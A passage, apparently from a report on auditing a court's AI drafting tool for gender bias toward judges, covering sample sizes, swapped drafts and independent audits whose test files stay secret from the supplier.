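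Two hundred files are too few to confirm such a small difference. If the tool had no gender effect and the same ordinary variation, the margin of error would still be about 3 points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 6,900 files. Auditing 200 files can reveal that a tool is badly biased, but it isn't enough to show that a tool's bias is acceptably small.

The same method works for age and religion, and the court should also vary the defendant's attributes to detect in-group effects. The toolkit by Xue and colleagues could help with the calculations. If the tool reads earlier drafts, the auditor should also swap one judge's drafts for another's. If the advice changes, the court will know that the tool treats judges differently, though the cause could be their legal views rather than their gender.

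The supplier should run these tests before it releases a new version, but it has an interest in passing them. The court should therefore repeat them after every change to the model or its instructions, and an independent auditor should do so at least once a year. The auditor should choose the files and keep them secret so that the supplier cannot adjust the tool to fit them. It should publish the results without the judges' names. If the tool fails, the auditor should test the repaired version on new files as well as the old ones, because a repair that works on one set of prompts may not work on another.
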